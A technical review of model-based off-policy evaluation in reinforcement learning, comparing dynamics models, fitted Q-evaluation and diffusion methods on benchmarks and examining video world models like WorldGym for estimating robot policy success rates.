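# Model-based off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning and its lessons for video world models that evaluate robot policies

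## What is off-policy evaluation, and where does a learned model come in?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is the task of estimating how well a policy would perform, using only data that other policies collected. A policy is the rule or network that chooses a robot's or agent's next action from what it observes. OPE is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Much of the older work was meant for medical treatment, education, advertising and web search, where trying out a bad policy is expensive or dangerous. Since about 2025, roboticists have worked on a new version of the problem, in which they run a robot policy inside a neural network that generates video and count how often the robot in the video succeeds.

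A typical case is a team that trains robot arms to handle objects. It has thousands of logged episodes, some steered by human operators and some by earlier policies. Its latest training runs have produced several new policies, and it wants to know which one is best and whether any is good enough to use. The team could run each policy on the robot many times, but a single trial may need someone to arrange the scene, reset it, recover from failures and watch the hardware, as Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFQE*. That work multiplies with every candidate and every round of development. Language-model developers can score a new checkpoint on standard benchmarks with little effort, whereas *GigaWorld-1* (2026) calls evaluation the primary bottleneck for robot policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind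 (2025) needed more than 1,600 real trials to check one evaluation method on eight policies and five tasks. Some trials are too dangerous to run, such as testing whether a robot will set a piece of plastic on a stove.

### States, rewards and the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step t the environment is in a state s, the policy picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. The number of steps is the horizon, H. A discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy value is the expected total reward:

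V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) ]

Here π is the policy, and E is the average over randomness in the starting state, the policy and the environment. A discount γ below 1 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

In robot manipulation, the reward is usually 0 until the episode ends, and then 1 for success or 0 for failure. With γ = 1, the policy value equals the success rate, but with a smaller γ it can be much lower. On the longest tasks of LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, Deng and colleagues measured a policy with a success rate of 0.43 and a discounted value of 0.029, because at γ = 0.99 a success that takes 270 steps has a discounted return of only about 0.07.

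Evaluation is more complicated for robots because they receive camera images, which don't show the full state. For example, a gripper may hide the object it holds. Two situations that look the same to the policy can therefore have different futures, and any estimator that uses only the image has to give both the same prediction.

### Logged data and coverage

The behaviour policy is the one that collected the data, and the target policy is the one being evaluated. In robot logs, the behaviour policy is often a mixture of human operators, scripted controllers and older networks. If the two policies were identical, the average logged reward would be enough to estimate the target policy's value. Off-policy evaluation is difficult because of distribution shift, the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the target policy produces.

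The severity of this problem depends on coverage, which is how well the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would meet. If every logged robot opened a drawer by its handle, and the new policy hooks a finger over the drawer's edge, the log contains no evidence on whether that works. An estimator will still return a number, but it will depend on how the estimator generalises.

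Coverage concerns states as much as actions, since a slightly different grasp at the start can lead to situations that no logged episode reached. Deng and colleagues saw something like this when they estimated how often a policy would complete chains of five tasks. Their estimate was 0.95 for the first task, against a true rate of 0.96, but 0.54 for all five in a row, against a true rate of 0.76. They attributed the growing error to sparser data at the points where the later tasks begin. Human demonstrations can also leave states uncovered, because they mostly show success and contain little about what follows a mistake. For LIBERO, Deng and colleagues therefore added 25 episodes per task from half-trained policies to the 50 demonstrations.

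### Three families of estimator

Importance sampling reweights logged outcomes by how much more likely the target policy was than the behaviour policy to take the logged actions. At every step of a logged episode, the analyst divides the target policy's probability for the logged action by the behaviour policy's probability for it. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight, and the estimate is the average of weight times total reward over all episodes. The method needs no model of the environment, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take and the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities, which robot datasets rarely record.

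Multiplying the ratios can make the estimate very noisy when episodes are long. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the target policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. A 50-step episode gets a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, if it contains only the action the target policy favours, and about 0.00001 if it contains only the other. The weights still average 1, but their variance over H steps is 1.04^H − 1, which is about 6 at 50 steps and about 330 million at 500. If the task always succeeds, the right answer is 1 and the estimate is the average weight. To bring the standard error down to 0.1, the team then needs about 610 episodes if each lasts 50 steps, and about 33 billion if each lasts 500. The two policies differ only slightly, and 500 steps is roughly the average length of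 the real block-stacking episodes that Deng and colleagues recorded.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave this problem its name. Weighted importance sampling partly addresses it by dividing by the average weight, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. A step-wise version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that this does not always reduce the variance over a finite horizon. The step-wise version also doesn't help when the only reward comes at the last step, as with robot success. The 2018 paper instead reweights single states by how often each policy visits them, which removes the long product of ratios. But the visit ratios are unknown and must be estimated, and according to Deng and colleagues,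 nobody has validated that step on high-dimensional images.

Direct methods use regression instead of weights, and come in two forms. The model-based form learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The analyst then produces rollouts, sequences in which the policy and the model respond to each other step by step, and averages the rewards. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) skips the dynamics model and learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. It repeatedly fits Q(s, a) to

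r + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state in the log and a′ is the action the target policy would take there. With a single reward at the end, each pass carries the news of success or failure one step further back, until Q at the starting states gives the estimate. No product of ratios appears in either form, so the variance is comparatively low. The price is bias. If the regression cannot represent the true function, or has to guess where data are missing, the estimate is off by an amount that, as Jiang and Li (2015) stress in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, is hard to work out from the data.

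Some hybrid methods start from a direct estimate and use importance weights only to correct its errors, the differences between its predictions and the logged outcomes. When the predictions are good, the large weights multiply only small errors. Jiang and Li extended this "doubly robust" idea from single decisions to sequences and proved that the estimate stays unbiased. Other hybrids use importance weights for the early part of an episode and the direct estimate for the rest. All of these methods still need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

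*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators and found that no family was best in every setting. Long horizons harmed every method, especially those with importance weights. A large mismatch between the behaviour and target policies also harmed every method, but tended to favour direct methods when data were scarce. When the behaviour policy's probabilities were poorly estimated, the other two families did worse than simple direct methods. Robot logs often combine long episodes, mixed operators and new target policies, so the practical choice is mostly between a dynamics model and FQE.

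### Video world models as estimators

A video world model is a dynamics model whose states are camera images. It generates the next frames from past frames and the robot's actions. To evaluate a policy, engineers start with an image, and the policy chooses actions from it. The model generates the frames that would follow, and these go back to the policy until the episode ends. A person or a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, then labels the video as success or failure, and the share of successes is the estimate. This is model-based OPE, with the video model as the learned transition function, the success judge as the learned reward function, and robot data that still come from policies other than the one being tested. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) sets up the problem in exactly these terms. Coverage therefore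 still matters, although large video models also learn from ordinary video without robots, and how far that fills the gaps is an empirical question.

FQE evaluates a policy without generating any video. Quevedo and colleagues concede that for a single task, a dynamics model may be harder to learn than the policy's value, and that its errors can compound over a rollout. They argue, however, that there are many tasks and policies but "only one physical world", so a single model can learn from data on all of them and then evaluate any policy, whereas FQE has to fit a new Q function for each target policy. This is a good argument for pooling data, but it does not show that a pooled model will be accurate about a contact or an object that the data barely contain. Quevedo and colleagues also found realistic object interaction hard to generate. Deng and colleagues favor FQE, which estimated policy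 values more accurately than three video world models in their tests. They leave open whether FQE could rank policies on tasks missing from its dataset, where a large pretrained video model should have the advantage.

### How to measure an evaluator

An evaluator can be used to estimate a policy's value or to select the best policy from a set. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) separates these two purposes, which require different measures. The table shows the true success rates of four invented policies and their scores from two invented evaluators, X and Y.

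| Policy | True success rate | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Absolute error is the distance between the estimated and the true value, |V̂ − V|. The four errors for X are 0.25, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.15. The mean for Y is 0.225. Some studies divide the error by the true value and report a percentage.

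Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, compares the estimated order of the policies with their true order and ignores the scores themselves. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where d is the difference between a policy's true and estimated rank and n is the number of policies. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. X swaps A and B, and Y swaps C and D, so for both Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

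Regret@k is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the best policy among the evaluator's top k. X ranks B first, so its regret@1 is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Y ranks A first, so its regret@1 is 0. At k = 2, both have a regret of 0 because both rank A in their top two. Regret@k suits a team that can run real trials on a short list of policies.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when we plot true values against estimates. It is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. X scores 0.97 and Y scores 0.58.

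Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, who wanted a measure for physics simulators. They objected that Pearson penalises a simulator whose scores follow a curve even if the order is right, and that it can swing on noise when the policies are about equally good. Spearman treats every swap alike, however large the true gap. MMRV weights each misordering by that gap:

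violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the evaluator orders policies i and j wrongly, otherwise 0

MMRV = the average over all policies i of the largest violation(i, j)

R is the true success rate, and a lower MMRV is better. X misorders A and B, whose true rates differ by 0.10. The largest violations for A, B, C and D are therefore 0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0, and their mean, the MMRV, is 0.05. Y misorders C and D, which differ by 0.30, so its MMRV is 0.15. X is better by MMRV, but Y is better by regret@1. Regret@1 suits a team that only wants to find the best policy, while MMRV suits one that wants to know whether each change to its training helped.

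Of these measures, only absolute error changes when the same amount is added to every score. Adding 0.15 to all of X's scores reduces its mean error from 0.15 to 0.05 and leaves every other figure the same. A team that will deploy only policies above 0.65 would reject all four policies in the table if it relied on X's scores, although A and B qualify. The Gemini Robotics Team found that its video model ranked policies accurately but predicted success rates below the real ones. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with real robot evaluation, but neither figure measures how far the scores were from the real ones.

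MMRV can also mislead, because it can never exceed the largest true gap between policies in the set. If all the policies lie within 0.05 of one another, even a completely reversed order scores 0.05 or less. Reporting several measures together is a partial safeguard, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) does this with Spearman, Pearson and MMRV.

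The number of policies and trials also matters. An evaluator that guesses at random will put four policies in perfect order one time in 24, and three policies one time in six. Deng and colleagues ranked four policies per LIBERO suite and three on the real robot, while Fu and colleagues used between 10 and 96 per task. The "true" success rates are also estimates. With 80 real trials and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06, so two policies 0.05 apart can swap places by chance. The choice of policies can also make an evaluator look more accurate than it is. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that good agreement on policies the simulator was tuned with may not hold for a policy that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits the model's errors.

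## How do learned dynamics models estimate a policy's value, and how accurate are they?

*Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021) describes the model-based OPE procedure that Fu and colleagues also used for their benchmark.

### The rollout algorithm

1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood. Choose the parameters θ that make the logged outcomes most probable, which means minimising −Σ log p_θ(s′, r | s, a) over all logged transitions.
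2. Draw a starting state s₀ from a set of real starting states.
3. For each of H steps, draw an action from the target policy, aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), then draw the next state and reward from the model, (sₜ₊₁, rₜ) ~ p_θ(· | sₜ, aₜ). Add γᵗrₜ to the rollout's return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n returns, R₁ to Rₙ. Their average is the estimate V̂.
5. Report the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by √n.

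Step 1 doesn't use the target policy, and no step uses the behaviour policy's action probabilities. If episodes can end early, the model also has to predict when they end, as in the version Voloshin and colleagues tested. If the model misses the end of a stacking task, for example, the policy can keep acting and knock over the finished stack.

The standard error in step 5 covers only part of the total error. If V_model is the policy's exact value inside the model, then

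V̂ − V = (V̂ − V_model) + (V_model − V)

The first bracket is the sampling error from running a finite number of rollouts, and the standard error describes its size. The second bracket is the model's own error, which more rollouts do not reduce. Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 55% of the time in the model. With 100 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.05. With 10,000, it is about 0.005, and an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from about 0.54 to 0.56, still far from the true rate of 0.70. The same applies when the model generates video, so a narrow error bar on a simulated success rate is not evidence that the simulator is accurate.

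### From counting to neural networks

The simplest dynamics model is a table of counts. In an environment with few states and actions, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a transition probability is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is how often the log contains action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is how often s′ came next. If a robot pushed a block at the table's edge 20 times and it fell 5 times, the model predicts a fall with probability 0.25. Fu and colleagues trace model-based OPE back to Cosmin Paduraru's 2007 master's thesis, which worked with small tables of this kind.

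Tables stop working when the state has many dimensions. An arm with seven joints, each divided into ten positions, has ten million configurations. Most of them never appear in the logs, and the formula gives 0/0 for those.

Factored models shrink the table by assuming that each state variable depends on only a few others. Ten on-off variables make 1,024 states, so a full table needs about a million probabilities per action. If each variable depends on only two variables of the previous state, 40 probabilities per action are enough. Hallak, Schnitzler, Mann and Mannor applied this to OPE in 2015, for cases where the analyst doesn't know in advance which variables depend on which. The reduction is valid only if the environment factors this way, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a strong assumption.

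Neural networks generalise between similar states instead of counting each one separately. The standard design takes the current state and action and outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension of the next state. It usually outputs the reward too. The model generates a step by drawing each dimension from its own Gaussian, or bell curve.

### How independent predictions produce impossible states

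Drawing each dimension separately assumes that, given the current state and action, the dimensions of the next state are independent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers accepted this assumption because they mostly worked in physics simulators, where the full state and the action determine the next state exactly. Without uncertainty, knowing one dimension adds no information about another. But a learned model is uncertain wherever contact is delicate, data are scarce or part of the state is hidden.

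A gripper that tries to lift a cup might succeed half the time, raising the cup to 10 cm with its fingers 6 cm apart. The other half of the time, the cup slips and stays on the table at 0 cm, and the fingers close completely. A Gaussian network trained on these outcomes predicts a cup height with a mean of 5 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a finger gap with a mean of 3 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. Its most likely prediction is a cup hovering at 5 cm between half-closed fingers, which never happens, and about one in six of its samples puts the cup below the table top.

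A more flexible network could learn that each dimension has two separate peaks. If it still sampled the dimensions independently, half of its samples would be mismatched, with the cup in the air while the fingers are closed and empty, or the cup on the table while the fingers stay 6 cm apart with nothing between them. The policy would then have to act from an impossible state, and the model would have to predict what follows without any such case in the data. A reward function that checks only the cup's height would also count the floating cup as a success.

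Autoregressive models remove the independence assumption by predicting one dimension at a time, each with knowledge of the dimensions already drawn:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′₁ | s, a) · p(s′₂ | s, a, s′₁) · p(s′₃ | s, a, s′₁, s′₂) · …

For the cup, the model draws the finger gap first and then a height that fits it. Paduraru had already built a tabular example on which a model that draws each dimension independently fails, and Zhang and colleagues brought the idea to continuous control with neural networks. Their network has the same form as before, with extra inputs for the dimensions drawn so far and for which dimension comes next. Each draw is still Gaussian, so the first dimension still has one broad peak. The fix therefore works better for mismatched dimensions than for in-between values. It also takes longer to run, because every step needs one pass through the network per state dimension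 and one for the reward, which makes 68 passes for a simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions.

Latent-variable models link the state's dimensions in another way. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gao et al., 2023) compresses each step's situation into 16 numbers. An encoder network learns to produce these numbers from logged states and actions. A decoder network learns to predict the next 16 numbers from the current ones and the action, and to predict the state and reward from the new numbers. For example, one number could represent whether the grip held, and the decoder would use it to predict both the cup's height and the finger gap.

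This design has a weakness for evaluation because the encoder receives the real next state during training, but the decoder runs alone during a rollout. Gao and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the internal states of the two networks similar in structure. Because a single decoder's quality depended on its random starting parameters, they also trained ten decoders on the same latent numbers and learned how much weight to give each one. Most of the trained models used only one to three of the ten.

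An energy-based model assigns every possible transition an energy E(s, a, s′) and makes p(s′ | s, a) proportional to exp(−E). It can in principle represent two sharp outcomes with nothing between them, but drawing a sample requires an iterative search for low-energy states at every step of every rollout.

### Diffusion models and guidance towards the target policy

A diffusion model is trained by gradually adding random noise to real examples and having a network learn to predict that noise. To generate a new example, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps. It removes noise from all dimensions together, so their values can be consistent with one another.

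Some researchers use diffusion to generate a whole trajectory at once, actions included. The advantage is that no step-by-step errors build up. The difficulty is that a model trained on the log generates what the behaviour policy would do. Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, correct for this with the importance weight described earlier. If τ is a trajectory and β is the behaviour policy, then

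p_π(τ) = p_β(τ) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Importance sampling would multiply logged returns by this product. STITCH-OPE instead uses the gradient of its logarithm to steer the generation. At each cleaning step, the network proposes a slightly less noisy trajectory with mean μ and covariance C. The method moves that mean to μ + C·g(τ), where

g(τ) = α ∇ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − λ ∇ Σₜ log β(aₜ | sₜ)

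The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the trajectory that raises a quantity fastest. The α term moves the trajectory towards actions that the target policy would choose, and the λ term moves it away from the behaviour policy's typical actions. An earlier method, policy-guided diffusion, had only the α term. Goli and colleagues tested the effect of the λ term in a two-dimensional toy problem where the behaviour policy turned one way and the target policy the other. Without it, the generated trajectories collapsed into the region where logged data were dense, including parts that the target policy would rarely visit.

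Setting α = λ = 1 reproduces the importance weight exactly, but in practice it can push trajectories so far from the data that they become physically infeasible. The best results came with λ between zero and α. With these settings, the method does not sample exactly from the target policy's distribution, even if the diffusion model has learned the distribution of the logged data perfectly.

The "stitching" in the name refers to building a long trajectory from short windows of w steps, each starting from the last state of the previous window. A window of 8 steps worked best, so a 768-step episode consists of 96 windows. Goli and colleagues prove an error bound that explains why short windows help. If π(a | s)/β(a | s) never exceeds κ, the bound contains the factor κ to the power w, while for whole-trajectory diffusion the exponent would be the full horizon. With κ = 1.5, this factor is about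 26 for 8 steps and about 10¹³⁵ for 768.

They tested the method on three simulated walking or running robots and two classic control problems. They used five random seeds, and ten target policies for each robot. The table gives the rank correlations, which have standard errors of up to 0.14.

| Task | FQE | One-step dynamics model | Policy-guided diffusion | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
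| Walker2d | 0.41 | 0.65 | −0.07 | 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Pendulum | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

When squared error and regret@1 are also counted, STITCH-OPE came first in 11 of Goli and colleagues' 15 comparisons. On Hopper, however, its regret@1 was 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary one-step model, so better overall ranking did not mean a better first choice of policy. On HalfCheetah, policy-guided diffusion had a clearly lower squared error. STITCH-OPE also did fairly well when the target policies were themselves diffusion models, a common design in robotics, coming first in 6 of 9 comparisons.

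A rollout in an ordinary dynamics model only requires the policy to return actions, but STITCH-OPE's guidance requires the gradient of the target policy's log-probability, and its λ term requires the same gradient for the behaviour policy. The guidance can still lead to infeasible trajectories if the target policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, adapt guided diffusion to language-model agents that, for example, shop on a website. The agent's actions are text, and it has to read each page before writing its next action, so the method can't generate a whole trajectory at once. Instead, it returns to alternating steps in which the agent acts, the diffusion model generates a compressed version of the whole next page, and the agent reads it and acts again.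 The agent's log-probabilities still guide each denoising step. Liu and colleagues report that the method ranked agents accurately across several multi-turn tasks.

On a real website, the next page depends on what the agent has done so far, not on which agent will read it. Guidance with the full ratio π/β preserves this, because the ratio's expected future value is 1 whichever page comes next. Liu and colleagues leave out β, which they assume the analyst doesn't know. Their simulated website therefore favours pages after which the evaluated agent would probably act as the logged agents did. They defend this as a way to keep rollouts close to the data, and it may well make rollouts more stable. But it could also hide the consequences of the behaviour that distinguishes a new agent from the logged ones.

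### A test of 33 estimators

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators and called into question several common beliefs, including the view, held by many researchers by 2019, that a dynamics model was the default direct method. Their eight environments ranged from a small graph with a handful of steps to Enduro, an Atari racing game with image observations and 1,000 steps. Two others were image versions of simple tasks, in which a car climbs a hill or an agent walks on a grid. They varied the amount of data, the horizon, the randomness and the mismatch between policies. They repeated each experiment with ten seeds and calculated the true value from 10,000 rollouts of the target policy.

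An estimator counted as near the best in an experiment if its squared error was within 10% of the lowest. The dynamics model met this standard in 6.6% of experiments and FQE in 23.7%. A hybrid estimator that uses FQE had the highest rate, at only 30.0%. The same hybrid with the dynamics model in place of FQE met the standard in 3.8%.

The model's results depended heavily on the setting. On small tabular problems with short horizons and a large policy mismatch, it was near the top in 20.3% of experiments, and Voloshin and colleagues found that it did well on tabular problems when data were plentiful. In settings that needed neural networks, it was never near the top as a stand-alone method. On the image version of the hill-climbing task, it was clearly worse than the best direct methods. Their explanation is that predicting a whole next state leaves more room for small errors than predicting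 one number, the expected return, and that these errors compound over a long horizon. On Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat averaging the logged returns.

These results are least favorable to dynamics models in the settings most like robot video, those with images and long episodes. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that FQE estimated values more accurately than three video world models. But the dynamics models in the 2019 study were small networks trained from scratch on each environment, and the study measured only the error of individual estimates, not how well an estimator could rank a set of policies. It also used only finite sets of actions, whereas robot arms have continuous ones.

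### DOPE with good coverage

Fu and colleagues addressed both gaps with a benchmark called DOPE (Deep Off-Policy Evaluation). It has continuous actions, a set of policies for each task, and two domains that differ in how well the data cover what those policies do.

The first domain builds on a collection of datasets called RL Unplugged and maximizes coverage. Its data come from agents that were still learning, so they include failures as well as successes. Four learning algorithms trained the target policies on the same data, which keeps the policies close to what the data contain. The domain has nine simulated tasks, with 40,000 to 3 million logged transitions. The states are joint positions, velocities and similar readings, with no images. The discount factor is 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of 200 steps.

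Zhang and colleagues supplied the dynamics models. For each task and model type, they tried 48 configurations and kept the one with the highest likelihood on held-out transitions. The table shows the benchmark's rank correlations for both model types and two versions of FQE, one that predicts the average return and one that predicts the whole distribution of returns.

| Task | Autoregressive model | Independent Gaussian model | FQE (average) | FQE (distribution) |
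|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Cheetah run | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Finger turn | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Fish swim | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid run | 0.90 | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Walker stand | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Walker walk | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Manipulator, insert ball | −0.33 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Manipulator, insert peg | 0.47 | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.23 |
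| Median | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The autoregressive model has the best median by a wide margin. It also has the lowest median absolute error, 9.7, against 12.7 and 27.9 for the two versions of FQE and 30.1 for the independent Gaussian model. Whether a dynamics model beats FQE therefore depends on the type of model, and testing only the independent Gaussian model would have suggested that FQE was better. Outside the two manipulation tasks, the autoregressive and independent Gaussian models differ most on the humanoid, which has the most state dimensions and so the most room for mismatches between dimensions.

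The models failed on the two manipulation tasks, which are the closest to what robot arms do. On ball insertion, the autoregressive model's ranking was worse than random. The best of its top five policies fell short of the best policy overall by 85% of the gap between the worst and best policies, compared with 37% for the better version of FQE. On peg insertion, the autoregressive model had the best ranking of the four methods, but its rank correlation was only 0.47, and the independent Gaussian model ranked the policies in nearly reverse order. The Gaussian model's mean absolute error on that task was 121, although the policies' true returns range only from roughly 10 to 40.

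A plausible reason is that small prediction errors matter more when a hand has to make contact with an object. A model of a running cheetah can be slightly wrong about a leg and still predict roughly the right speed, but a small error in a ball's position determines whether the hand grips it. The two manipulation tasks are also the only ones of the nine that Fu and colleagues classify as needing several stages of behaviour in the right order.

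On the tasks where the autoregressive model did worse than FQE, it gave all policies similar values. On the tasks where FQE did worse, FQE greatly overestimated the value of poor policies. The second failure is harder to notice, because a team can tell from similar values that the ranking means little, but could mistake an overestimated policy for a good one.

### DOPE with distribution shift

The second domain uses D4RL, a collection whose data come from random behaviour, human demonstrations and partly trained agents. The target policies come from separate training runs, so they often reach states that rarely appear in the data. Fu and colleagues report an overall rank correlation of 0.25 for this domain, compared with 0.69 for the domain with good coverage. The median rank correlation for the version of FQE that appears in both domains fell from 0.70 to 0.21. No method estimated values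 well in a set of mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross.

Their results for this domain contain no dynamics models, so DOPE does not show how models compare with FQE under shift. Later papers provide some of that comparison. Gao and colleagues trained groups of ten autoregressive models on 32 of the D4RL tasks, which include simulated runners and a robotic hand that opens doors, swings a hammer and twirls a pen. They took the FQE results from DOPE. The autoregressive models and FQE both generally did better than the other older estimators. The models' advantage was clearer in ranking than in absolute error, partly because the models underestimated most of the good policies. The latent-variable model did better still. By their count, it reached the best level in 31 of the 32 tasks for rank correlation and 29 for regret@1, but in only 15 for absolute error.

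The STITCH-OPE experiments also compare a one-step dynamics model with FQE on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah from D4RL. The dynamics model ranked policies better than FQE on all three. On Hopper, it also had a lower error at every horizon from 128 to 1,000 steps. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) tests another candidate, a pretrained trajectory model, on 15 D4RL datasets.

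The size of the advantage depends on which FQE results are used. On the same Hopper and Walker2d data, FQE had rank correlations of −0.29 and −0.09 in Fu and colleagues' runs, and 0.17 and 0.41 in Goli and colleagues' runs. The discount and the number of policies differed slightly, but with only ten or eleven policies per task, chance and implementation details can also change rank correlations considerably. Fu and colleagues typically report an uncertainty of around 0.3 for a rank correlation on an individual D4RL task.

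Every result here comes from a team with its own method in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Goli and colleagues each found that the model they had proposed did best. Cameron Voloshin, Hoang Le and Yisong Yue, who wrote the 2019 comparison with Nan Jiang, had introduced FQE earlier that year, and FQE did well in their tests. People tune the method they know best, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that any test was unfair. The safest conclusion is that a good dynamics model can match or beat FQE when the state is a short list of physical readings, and that neither is reliable on manipulation tasks or under strong shift.

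### One model for many policies

Dynamics models also avoid repeated training, an advantage that doesn't depend on which method is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also point out that one trained model can evaluate every policy in an environment, while FQE needs a new fit for each. The largest set of policies in DOPE requires 96 fits, and a team that saves a checkpoint every few hours needs another fit for each checkpoint.

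This saves less computation than the count suggests, because the model has to generate rollouts for each policy it evaluates. One 1,000-step rollout of the autoregressive humanoid model takes 68,000 passes through the network, and an estimate needs many rollouts. Once FQE has fitted its value function, it only has to evaluate that function at the starting states. The computation per rollout matters more with a video world model, because each step requires generating images. Some guided models also need a little training for each policy. For example, the method of Liu and colleagues fits a small adapter network for every new agent.

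Evaluating every candidate policy in the same model can also make the ranking more accurate. If the policies visit similar states, the model's errors shift their scores by similar amounts and leave the order intact. Separately fitted Q functions each have different errors, which can shift the scores by different amounts. The benefit disappears when one policy behaves differently from the rest. For example, if one policy opens a drawer by hooking its edge while the others pull the handle, and the model has learned only what happens when a gripper does the latter, the error affects only that policy's score.

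## How do video world models evaluate robot policies, and do they agree with real trials?

Quevedo and colleagues published the first version of WorldGym, a system for model-based OPE with video, in 2025 under the name World-model-based Policy Evaluation. They tested it mainly against a physics simulator. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version with real robots.

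### A rollout in WorldGym

The evaluation starts with one image from a real robot's camera and an instruction. Examples on the project page of Quevedo and colleagues include putting an eggplant into a pot and taking grapes out of one. The rollout has four steps:

1. The policy receives the image and the instruction, and returns one action or a short sequence of actions.
2. The world model generates one new frame per action. It is a diffusion model that works on compressed images, with the actions and earlier frames as inputs. A decoder turns its output back into a normal image.
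3. The policy receives the newest generated frame and chooses its next actions. This continues for up to 40 steps, according to *World-Gymnast* (2026), which uses WorldGym to test policies.
4. The vision-language model GPT-4o receives a few of the frames and the instruction, and judges whether the robot completed the task. It gives five independent verdicts, and the majority decides.

When a world model starts from a single image, engineers can edit that image to test scenes that nobody has set up in reality. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a third-party summary of the 2026 paper, reports that adding distracting objects lowered the simulated success rate of OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, from 67.4% to 39.4%. Only real trials with the same objects could confirm this prediction, because the edited scene may be unfamiliar to the world model too.

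### What changes when the state is an image

The dynamics models in the previous section received a list of positions and velocities. A video model instead receives camera images, which don't show the full state. WorldGym partly makes up for this by giving the model several earlier frames. In the first version, Quevedo and colleagues found that arm movements were most accurate with about nine frames of context and that 19 frames made them worse. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes some later systems, such as Ctrl-World, that generate several camera views and keep a longer memory.

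Video models can also make new kinds of error. Quevedo and colleagues show an example in which an orange disappears, whereas a model whose state includes the orange's position could misplace it but not remove it. They suggest that such errors occur because the training videos contain far fewer frames of contact with objects than of free arm movement. The policy then has to act on the faulty image, and a policy trained on real photographs may react badly to a smeared or half-vanished object. Its score therefore depends partly on how well it tolerates the model's visual errors.

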